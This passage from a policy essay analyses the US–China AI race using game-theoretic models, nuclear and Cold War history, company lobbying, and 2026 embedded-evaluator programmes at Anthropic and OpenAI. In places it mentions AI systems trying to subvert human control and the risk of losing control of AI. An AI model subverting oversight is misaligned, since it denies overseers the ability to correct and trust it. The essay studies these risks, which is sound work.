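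There is also evidence on the other side. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal of AI development. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese companies also compete hard. In 2026 every model in the top ten of one web programming ranking came from Anthropic, Alibaba or the Chinese start-up Zhipu.

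Much of this evidence fits together if China wants to lead in AI but isn't rushing to build superintelligence. A company can aim for superintelligence without its government making that a national priority, and a government can want the world's best AI industry without believing that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world. American officials therefore have good grounds to fear losing markets to China, but much weaker grounds to fear that Beijing is about to build a superintelligence.

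Another possibility is that China wants to race but lacks the means. American export controls have limited its supply of advanced chips, and a country that can't win a race for computing power has good reason to concentrate on cheap models and practical uses. If so, China might start racing once it had enough chips. American planners had a similar worry about the Soviet Union, fearing the missiles it might build even after they learned how few it had. But Rendall and colleagues warn that if Americans insist China is already racing, it may feel compelled to start.

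Chinese commentators describe the Americans as frightened. In September 2026 the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, quoted experts who saw no real conflict between Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't. The experts thought both groups wanted to contain China and were acting out of anxiety over the competition (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Qi reads even Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to protect America's lead.

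A party newspaper has a strong incentive to portray the United States as nervous and China as catching up, so the article is poor evidence of what American or Chinese leaders privately think. But the suspicion has some basis. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so a Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether his slowdown is meant to be mutual. Concern about catastrophe had nonetheless put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

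### Who gains from each message?

Technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China, and some of them gain from it. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The US Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missiles may have been one such case. Much of Rendall and colleagues' evidence on AI comes from work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, who in April 2026 described technology companies as "power brokers" in the US-China race.

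A company that wants fewer rules and faster permits for data centres benefits if politicians believe that China is close behind. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, who soon afterwards opposed a joint slowdown, recommended "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such actions would help Meta whether or not China was racing. A chipmaker that wants to sell to China has the opposite interest, because export permission is easier to get if the American lead looks safe.

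The companies' warnings can be true even if the companies gain from them, and the companies can't have invented the rivalry. The United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and long before AI companies became major lobbyists in Washington. Nvidia lost sales as a result. RAND found that worry about China doesn't depend on knowing about AI, which also suggests that the companies were speaking to people who already distrusted China. The companies probably made the rivalry look more like a race to superintelligence, but it is hard to say how much this affected policy.

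A president can claim credit by saying that the country is far ahead in AI, and can ask for support to defend that lead by saying that it is in danger. Trump did both in September 2026, when AI was already an issue in the November elections. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the warnings of AI company leaders as overblown or self-serving. The companies' warnings about China are no less self-serving but seem to have met with less suspicion.

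Trump and Sacks also both advised keeping regulation light, although Trump described a large lead and Sacks a small one. If officials would have given that advice whatever the size of the lead, they probably didn't base it on their estimates of who was ahead.

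## Would more accurate estimates of who is ahead slow the race?

If a developer races because it overrates its chances of winning, information or training that lowers its estimate might slow it down. The training may not need to be long, since two minutes of it made Friedman's officials more cautious. But a developer that finds its lead is smaller than it thought may cut corners to protect it. Two mathematical models show when accurate estimates make a race safer and when they make it more dangerous.

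### A race with three amounts of knowledge

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works properly, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% risk of causing a disaster.

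A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on precautions gains them little.

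Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ = 1.5.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. If one team lowered its safety level by 0.03, its chance of winning would rise by 2 percentage points (0.03 divided by 1.5). A win is worth 0.75, so the team would gain 0.015. But it already wins half the time, and each of those wins would now be 3 percentage points more likely to end in disaster, so it would also lose 0.015. These cancel out, so the team has no reason to change its safety level.

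In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth to say that a team doesn't know its own capability, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.4 chooses 0.7, and a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weak team will probably lose, and its precautions matter only if it wins, so it gives up little by reducing them. The winner's capability is 1 on average, so its average safety level is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

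If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the stronger team always wins, and its safety level depends on the size of its lead. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is about 52%.

The table adds the results of the same formulas for other settings, changing one thing at a time.

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
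| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| µ rises to 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Five teams | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest state in this model, but no developer can return to it. When teams already know their own strength, also learning their rivals' strength hardly changes the risk in the first row, doubles it when capability matters more, and slightly lowers it when the teams are less hostile.

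The doubling happens because teams that know their own strength but not their rival's take big risks only when they are weak. A weak team can win only against another weak team, and such pairs become rare as µ grows. Two teams that know each other's strength take big risks whenever they are close in strength, even if both are strong.

### Why a near-tie is dangerous

Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and both teams know it. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard can win by choosing just under 0.2. The laggard would then have almost a 20% chance of success, which is better than losing and getting nothing. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own safety level to 0.3. Even if the laggard then dropped every precaution, it could only draw level.

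With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A lead of 0.3 means a 70% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.05 a 95% risk. A leader that is a full point ahead can take every precaution. With two teams and µ = 1.5, the median lead is 0.44, so half of all races have a risk above 56%.

Lower enmity helps because the laggard benefits from the leader's success. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

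### When a small lead does not settle the race

In this model, the team with the higher score wins for certain, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption because research involves luck. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

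The decisiveness of the race, *m*, determines how much a lead affects the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance regardless of who is ahead. A lead of 0.1 gives a 60% chance of winning at *m* = 4 and a 99% chance at *m* = 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that telling states about each other's capabilities has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut corners. The second effect weakens when luck matters more, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When *m* is 6, a lead of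 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning, so openness makes this race more dangerous only if quite small leads greatly improve the chance of winning.

The next table uses their equations to work out the risk of disaster when both states know the gap and the enmity is 1.

| Decisiveness | The two are level | Leader is 0.5 ahead | Leader is 1 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| *m* = 4 | 50% | 40% | 15% |
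| *m* = 10 | 80% | 58% | 18% |
| Higher score always wins | 100% | 50% | 0% |

When the two competitors are level, each chooses a safety level of 2/*m*, or 1 if *m* is below 2. A tie is safe in the top row but would be disastrous in the bottom one. The small risk in the top row comes from a competitor that is behind, cuts corners and then gets lucky.

Decisiveness can rise during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew enough to forecast how long the work would take, and the United States was spending far more to speed it up. If AI follows the same course, publishing information about capabilities would be useful early on but more dangerous near the end.

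In the results so far, only the winner could cause a disaster, but a losing AI developer also trains and tests dangerous systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well, both sides take fewer precautions. Each side's precautions now partly benefit its rival, so each relies more on the other's. With two teams, neither of which knows either team's capability, the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5% if the winner's and loser's precautions count equally.

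### What if the rivals are mistaken?

Both models assume that the rivals have correct beliefs about the odds. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows how likely each possible value is, so learning the true value reduces its uncertainty without correcting a bias. Neither model directly tests what would happen if an overconfident developer received a less favorable estimate of its position than its own.

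Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations still allow a rough calculation. Suppose *m* is 4, the enmity is 1, and one side is wrong about the gap. That side chooses the safety level that would be right if its belief were true and its rival shared it. The rival knows the real gap and doesn't notice the mistake. The table shows the risk of disaster before and after the mistaken side learns the real gap.

| Mistake | Risk before | Risk after |
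|---|---|---|
| Leader thinks it is 1 ahead, but the two are level | 44% | 50% |
| Laggard thinks the two are level, but it is 1 behind | 6% | 15% |
| Leader thinks the two are level, but it is 1 ahead | 51% | 15% |

In these examples, correcting overconfidence makes a disaster more likely, while correcting fear makes it much less likely. The percentages depend on the chosen numbers, but the reasons behind them apply more generally.

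### An overconfident leader learns that its lead is small

The leader in the top row is overconfident. It takes every precaution because it expects to win 78% of the time anyway, but it actually wins only 12% of the time because its equally capable rival is less careful. Once it knows the truth, fear of falling behind leads it to cut its safety level from 1 to 0.5, the level its rival has already chosen.

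The correction raises the risk by only 6 percentage points, because the careful leader was usually losing to the careless rival anyway. The increase is larger if the rival had noticed the leader's complacency. The rival could then have won fairly easily with a safety level of about 0.8, and the total risk would have been about 14%, compared with 50% after the correction.

If two equal rivals both think they are a full point ahead, both take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. If both think they are a point behind, each chooses a safety level of about 0.32 and the risk is 68%. Mutual optimism therefore makes this race safer, although it can prevent states on the brink of war from reaching a bargain.

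That surprising result depends on the choice of whether to race, which the model leaves out. In the earlier worked example, an actor less confident of winning needed less trust in its rival before it would hold back. A leader that learns its lead is smaller than it thought is therefore slightly more willing to stop, but it is likely to be less careful if it carries on. Correcting a leader's overconfidence makes most sense when there is an agreement for it to join.

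A published estimate would also reach the laggard and could make it less willing to hold back. In the worked example, a laggard that thought it had a 20% chance of winning would need 44% trust in the leader to hold back. If the estimate convinced it that the race was even, it would need 85%. Briefing the leader privately would avoid this effect, though the laggard might find out anyway.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a case in which a more accurate estimate of a rival's progress helped start a race. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower gave low priority to the speed of the American one. After the Soviets launched Sputnik, he made the American programme a priority again. A test failed in December, but the first American satellite was in orbit by the end of January 1958.

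South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals did not start programmes in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a race that secrecy prevented. They give only one historical example for each combination of gap between rivals (small or large) and information (public or private), so the examples illustrate their argument without testing it.

### An overconfident laggard learns that it is far behind

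A state that learns it is behind may give up or become desperate. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states that know they are behind to be more cautious. They point out that Argentina and Brazil accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty although they have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, while North Korea chose to build them because it was hostile enough to its rivals.

In the model, correcting a laggard's estimate can make the race more dangerous when enmity is at its maximum. A laggard that learns it is a full point behind lowers its safety level from 0.5 to 0.32, because it will now probably lose and its precautions are useful to it only if it wins. Public information about who is ahead makes the race safer overall only because the leader takes more precautions. If the leader already knew it was far ahead, correcting the laggard brings no such benefit, and the risk rises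 from 6% to 15%.

The laggard can react the other way when there is less enmity. At an enmity of 0.5 and *m* = 10, it raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.6 when it learns that it is a full point behind, because it would rather see the leader succeed than win with a system likely to cause a disaster.

The laggard in these equations can't leave the race, because Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that every state takes part with a fixed budget. They suggest that a fuller model would let states stay out, as most countries have done with nuclear weapons. If the laggard in the table dropped out after learning its true position, the risk would fall to zero, because the leader is taking every precaution. In the worked example with a cost to racing, an actor held back even without any trust once its chance of winning fell below 15%.

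Correcting a laggard's overconfidence therefore works best if the laggard can tolerate defeat. If it is capable and very hostile, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues, learning that it is further behind than it thought could replace its overconfidence with fear and lead it to gamble.

### A fearful leader learns that it is well ahead

Correcting this mistake brings the largest improvement in the table. The leader thought the race was even, so it chose a safety level of 0.5. Once it learns that it is a full point ahead, it takes every precaution and the risk falls from 51% to 15%. Its chance of winning also falls, from 96% to 78%, because it uses its lead to be safer. But it cares about winning with an AI that works, and the chance of that rises from 48% to 78%.

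Complacency in the leader is useful as long as its estimate of its lead is right. If the estimate exaggerates the lead, the leader becomes overconfident, takes more precautions than its real lead allows, and probably loses to a less careful rival. An accurate estimate can also go out of date while the leader still relies on it.

A leader that learns its position is stronger than it thought may also be tempted to finish the race, because the more likely it is to win, the more trust it needs before it will hold back. It may race more carefully than before, but it is harder to bring into an agreement.

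The missile gap shows that correcting a mistaken estimate may do little to slow a race. Most of the American build-up came after satellite photographs had corrected the overestimate of Soviet missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. An earlier correction might have worked better, before the missile programmes had political support and funding, but the case doesn't show that it would have.

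### How close were the leading AI models?

A near-tie is the relevant case, because the leading public models were close in November 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on 9 November, above the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the index.

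Google was not far behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place in October. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 that month, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Other rankings differed on who was first. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Fable 5.2. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test of economically valuable work, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found a similar split between the companies' previous models.

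Even a single index leaves some doubt about which model is ahead. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch, after updating its method, put the chance that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic who were each certain that their own company was ahead would both have been overconfident.

Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that the leader in a field this close will take hardly any precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model allows a much safer result if small leads don't settle the race. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that the top AI laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety. They attribute this to the uncertainty of research, which means a small advantage isn't worth the risk of an accident.

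Lower enmity could also explain it. Two evenly matched rivals with an enmity of 0.5 and *m* = 4 would both take every precaution, while the same rivals with an enmity of 1 would take half of them. Companies that could accept second place may feel less enmity than governments that expect the winner to dominate them, so the same small gap could be more dangerous between countries than between companies.

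Rankings of public models also don't show how far each company has got with its unreleased models. Developers know roughly how their released models compare but have to guess about the unreleased ones, so their situation lies between the private-information and public-information cases in the theoretical models.

Each model release already gives companies a new estimate of their position, so more accurate rankings alone are unlikely to slow them down. They might learn more from an accurate estimate of how much a small lead matters (*m*). Suppose two level rivals with an enmity of 1 both think that *m* is 10 when it is really 4. Each chooses a safety level of 0.2, for an 80% risk of disaster. If they learned the true value, each would choose 0.5, and the risk would fall to 50% without either having to believe it was losing. For this reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against believing unfounded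 hype about rapid and certain progress.

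## What would reassure rivals enough to slow down?

A developer that races out of fear wants to know whether its rival would hold back too. The rival can promise to, but it would make the same promise if it were determined to win. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk can prevent an arms race only because most countries mainly want to match each other. A developer that suspects its rival is determined to win needs stronger evidence than a promise.

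### Why actions reassure better than words

A step is evidence of good will only if an actor bent on winning would not take it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd calls such steps costly signals. He finds that trustworthy actors can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) turned Kydd's theory into a two-round game played for money. Each player is secretly benign or hostile. In the final round, a benign player gets $1 if both players cooperate and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner. For a hostile player, those two payoffs are reversed. Either type gets 33 cents if neither player cooperates, and nothing for cooperating alone. The opening round has the same payoffs, scaled up or down.

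Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and the stakes are the same in the first and final rounds. A hostile player could cooperate at first to win its partner's trust. This costs it 33 cents, whatever the partner does, for a one-in-three chance of an extra 67 cents in the final round. That chance is worth about 22 cents, so a hostile player loses money on average by faking. A benign player also takes a risk by cooperating first, but this costs it only 11 cents on average and brings the same 22 cents later.

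A player who isn't benign would gain by faking good will if the opening stakes were less than two-thirds of the final ones. If they were more than twice the final ones, even a benign player would find cooperating too risky. Between those limits, only benign players cooperate, so a player can prove good will by cooperating.

In theory, a workable range of opening stakes exists however little the players trust each other, but it can be very narrow. If each saw only a 10% chance that the other was benign, the opening stakes would have to be between 20% and 25% of the final stakes, a range real rivals could easily miss.

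Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game. As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the final round when the opening stakes were moderate. Cooperation in the opening round was also better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were high. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative opening moves when the opening stakes were a fifth of the final ones, and nearly 85% when they were double.

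But reassurance helped much less than the theory predicts. When players started with one-in-three trust, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the end, even at moderate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are an imperfect guide to how heads of government behave, but it would be surprising if governments, which have more to lose, were more trusting.

Calling for a slowdown in an AI race risks little, so a hostile actor could easily do it too. Waiting 90 days before using a new model to build the next one would be more convincing, because it would use up a good part of the lead that David Sacks thinks the United States has over China. A government that wanted mutual restraint might risk giving up that lead, which one bent on winning would hate to do.

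### What each kind of reassurance changes

In the worked example with a cost to racing, mutual restraint was worth 3 points to each of two equal rivals. Racing alone was worth 2.80, racing each other at even odds was worth 1.15, and holding back alone was worth 0. Each rival would hold back only if it thought the other was at least 85% likely to do the same. The table shows which of these quantities each kind of reassurance would change.

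| Reassurance | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verification that a rival has slowed | Raises trust, and makes holding back alone less dangerous | A cheat may win before anyone notices |
| An enforceable share of the benefits | Raises the loser's payoff | The winner may stop paying |
| Penalties for breaking a deal | Lowers the payoff from racing alone | They must take effect before the cheat wins |
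| Technology in return for restraint | Pays the laggard for holding back | It works only for some gaps between the rivals |

Even imperfect verification can help a great deal. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of catching a cheat early enough to join the race on equal terms. The trust each side needs then falls from 85% to 36%, and with an 80% chance it falls to 13%. Early warning protects the side that held back and reduces what the other side gains by cheating.

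Early warning helps even when racing has no other downside. In that version of the example, no amount of trust was enough to make an actor hold back without early warning, but with a 50% chance of it, 61% trust would be enough.

Countries need to detect a rival's cheating in time to respond. Abraham and colleagues point out that countries need verification both to show that they are holding back and to know when to punish a rival that isn't. In one version of their model, both countries hold back until one cheats, and then both accelerate permanently. With the payoffs above, and leaving out any profits made along the way, a country that cheats gains 1.65 points if AGI arrives before its rival notices, but loses 0.5 points either way because it has started a race. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off on average if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival notices is below about 30%. An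 inspection that took six months might be good enough if AGI were ten years away, but not if it were one year away.

Guaranteeing the loser an enforceable share of the gains would help, even if the share were far from equal. In the worked example, two equal rivals needed no trust once the loser was sure of a tenth of the gains. In the one-round model by Abraham and colleagues, the same share would lower the cost of racing needed to make restraint stable from 1.65 to 0.48. But the loser would be relying on the winner to keep paying, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

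Penalties have the same problem. If racing has no other downside, winning alone is worth only 0.30 more than an equal split, so a fine of more than half the winnings would remove the incentive to cheat. But nobody could collect a fine from a state that had just gained the power to dominate everyone else. Sanctions would have to start while the cheating state still needed things that other countries could withhold.

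### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also share technology with a laggard that agrees to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models this kind of bargain and names it after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the state that found it and hurts the other. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both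 race from then on.

In Stafford and Trager's main example, the bargain works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard has too good a chance of overtaking it and prefers to race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it will probably win anyway, so it won't share. They call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears when ordinary AI discoveries are valuable enough for even a distant laggard to keep doing research. When those discoveries are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own or can be persuaded to.

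The leader shares because it fears losing. In the main example, the penalty for losing is 4 points in every later period. When Stafford and Trager cut this penalty to 1, the laggard would gladly give up, but the leader no longer had enough reason to share, and the bargain failed at every gap between the two. Reassuring a leader that losing would be tolerable could therefore make this kind of deal fail.

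Overconfidence could also destroy the bargain. Suppose the true gap is two. A leader that thinks it is three ahead would refuse to share, and a laggard that thinks it is only one behind would refuse to stop. Giving either one a more accurate estimate could save the bargain.

A leader that wants a laggard to stop racing sometimes has to share technology because cash won't work. If the leader pays cash, the gap between them keeps growing. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was five discoveries ahead, because a laggard that far behind would no longer be a threat. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing when the gap reached four. The leader can foresee that, so it would stop paying at three. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology can prevent this by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.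 Stafford and Trager find that cash deals tend to fail this way when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off, while in other cases cash works and sharing technology doesn't.

They also test what happens when one side can't see what the other is doing. A laggard may not bother with secret research if transformative AI is distant or accidents would do serious damage, since it receives the leader's discoveries anyway. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can agree to hand one over at fixed intervals. But a leader may go a while without finding anything new to hand over, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating, so the deal may collapse even though nobody cheated.

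The draft paper's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, which would have required them to forgo the bomb without getting anything in return. They accepted a later version that promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. According to the paper, alliances also helped limit the spread, and some studies found that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received civilian help.

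The nuclear comparison is weakest on a frightened laggard's main worry, domination by its rival. In 1968 several countries already had the bomb, and others had some idea of what it was like to live alongside them. A laggard in AI would be letting its rival become the first to build something whose effects nobody knows. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard accepts the bargain because it would probably have lost anyway and gets useful technology in the meantime. It still suffers the full harm of losing when transformative AI arrives, so the bargain doesn't protect it from domination.

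### Would losing be as bad as rivals fear?

Rivals might also relax if they came to believe that second place was tolerable. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that leads in AI don't last because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. The company said little about how the model worked, but the release showed that the approach was worth copying. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. In April 2026 DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

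Rivals can also train on a leader's outputs. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They add that an AI race has no finish line. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, crippling it or frightening it into submission.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough for any of those. If AI advances in steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Getting far ahead is hard when rivals can steal the model. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only the top level would stop a determined state. A country that is behind could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. That threat makes domination less likely, but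 it should reassure nobody very much.

Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They think these leads are different because they depend on factories and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than software.

Believers in a decisive advantage have a better reply, that AI may soon improve itself. If capabilities double every year, a four-month lead puts the leader about 26% ahead. If they double every month, the same lead makes the leader's AI 16 times as capable. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to prevent such growth. But ABC News reported that METR estimated Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. METR cautions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the unpublished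 evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. If the estimate is right, a six-month lead now covers as much progress as a twelve-month lead did a year earlier.

A leader can also stop some of the leaks by not releasing its models, since nobody can train on the outputs of a model that its developer keeps to itself. DeepSeek learned from o1 because OpenAI released it. The record so far is good evidence that rivals catch up with released models, but much weaker evidence about whether they would catch up during a final stretch in which the leader releases nothing.

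An actor that partly doubts the winner would dominate is only partly reassured. Suppose an actor in the worked example isn't sure whether the winner would take everything or leave the loser a tenth. The table shows how much trust the actor needs before it will hold back, at even odds and with a cost of 0.5 for racing.

| Chance it gives to the winner taking everything | Trust it needs |
|---|---|
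| 100% | 85% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 0% | None |

Persuading a rival convinced that the race will end in domination that the chance is only 50% would hardly change its behaviour. Lowering the estimate of a rival that already thinks domination unlikely could make it much easier to reassure, but even a 10% chance leaves a real need for trust.

### What the companies have agreed to

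The AI companies took some steps towards verification in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had begun work with access similar to an employee's.

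EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR has six people at Anthropic using company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their tasks are narrower. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

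NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the company has not kept Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

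These programmes mainly examine whether AI systems are safe. A frightened rival would also want to know how fast a company is moving and whether it is keeping a promise to slow down. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to covering this, because it examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the cuts and say which conclusions depended on them. So OpenAI can read METR's conclusion about its competitor, but it cannot check much of the reasoning.

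Removing the evidence may have been sensible, since publishing it could have helped rivals go faster. But it also means Anthropic gave up less by letting evaluators in, which makes that step a weaker signal. A company bent on winning might well let evaluators in if it could keep its most useful secrets and didn't have to slow down.

Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. He argues that METR has too few staff, that they have close social ties to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. Apollo Research is more hopeful, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

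METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping a promise, without revealing secrets. The companies would first have to make a promise about their pace that METR could check, and let it report violations quickly. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but those tests covered the models' behavior, not how fast the companies were building new ones.

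Nothing comparable exists between states. The evaluators work for groups that American companies chose, and the accord is between those companies and their own government. China cannot check what METR reports, and neither arrangement shows the United States what Chinese laboratories are doing. If the United States did slow down, China would have to rely mostly on its spies to confirm it.

### When reassurance backfires

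A rival that wants to win can exploit reassurance. In the game that Yoder and Haynes tested, hostile players gained most by cooperating while little was at stake and betraying their partners once the stakes were high. An AI developer could likewise honour a pause on small models, wait for its competitors to relax, and break the agreement to build the model that might decide the race.

A laggard doesn't have to be especially hostile to take advantage of a pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that races has a 15% risk of losing control of its AI if it wins, while a state that pauses has no such risk. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both sides race or both pause. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%.

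Whether the leader and the laggard pause or race depends on how bad each thinks losing control would be, compared with how good a safe victory would be. By the paper's equations, the leader pauses whatever its rival does if it thinks losing control would be more than about 1.4 times as bad as winning would be good. The laggard has less to lose by gambling, so it pauses only if it thinks losing control would be more than about 3.6 times as bad. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome the paper calls Subversion. A leader in that position would need to make the laggard more afraid of losing control of AI, because proof of the leader's restraint would only make racing more attractive.

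Verification can also cause overconfidence. An inspector who confirms that a rival has slowed down may reveal how weak the rival is, and the other side may then decide it can win and become less willing to hold back. An inspector could reduce this danger by reporting only whether each side has kept its promise, not what it has built.

If evaluators report that a company's models look safe and the company believes them, it will think racing is less dangerous and have less reason to slow down. The report can therefore undo the effect of reassuring the company about its rivals.

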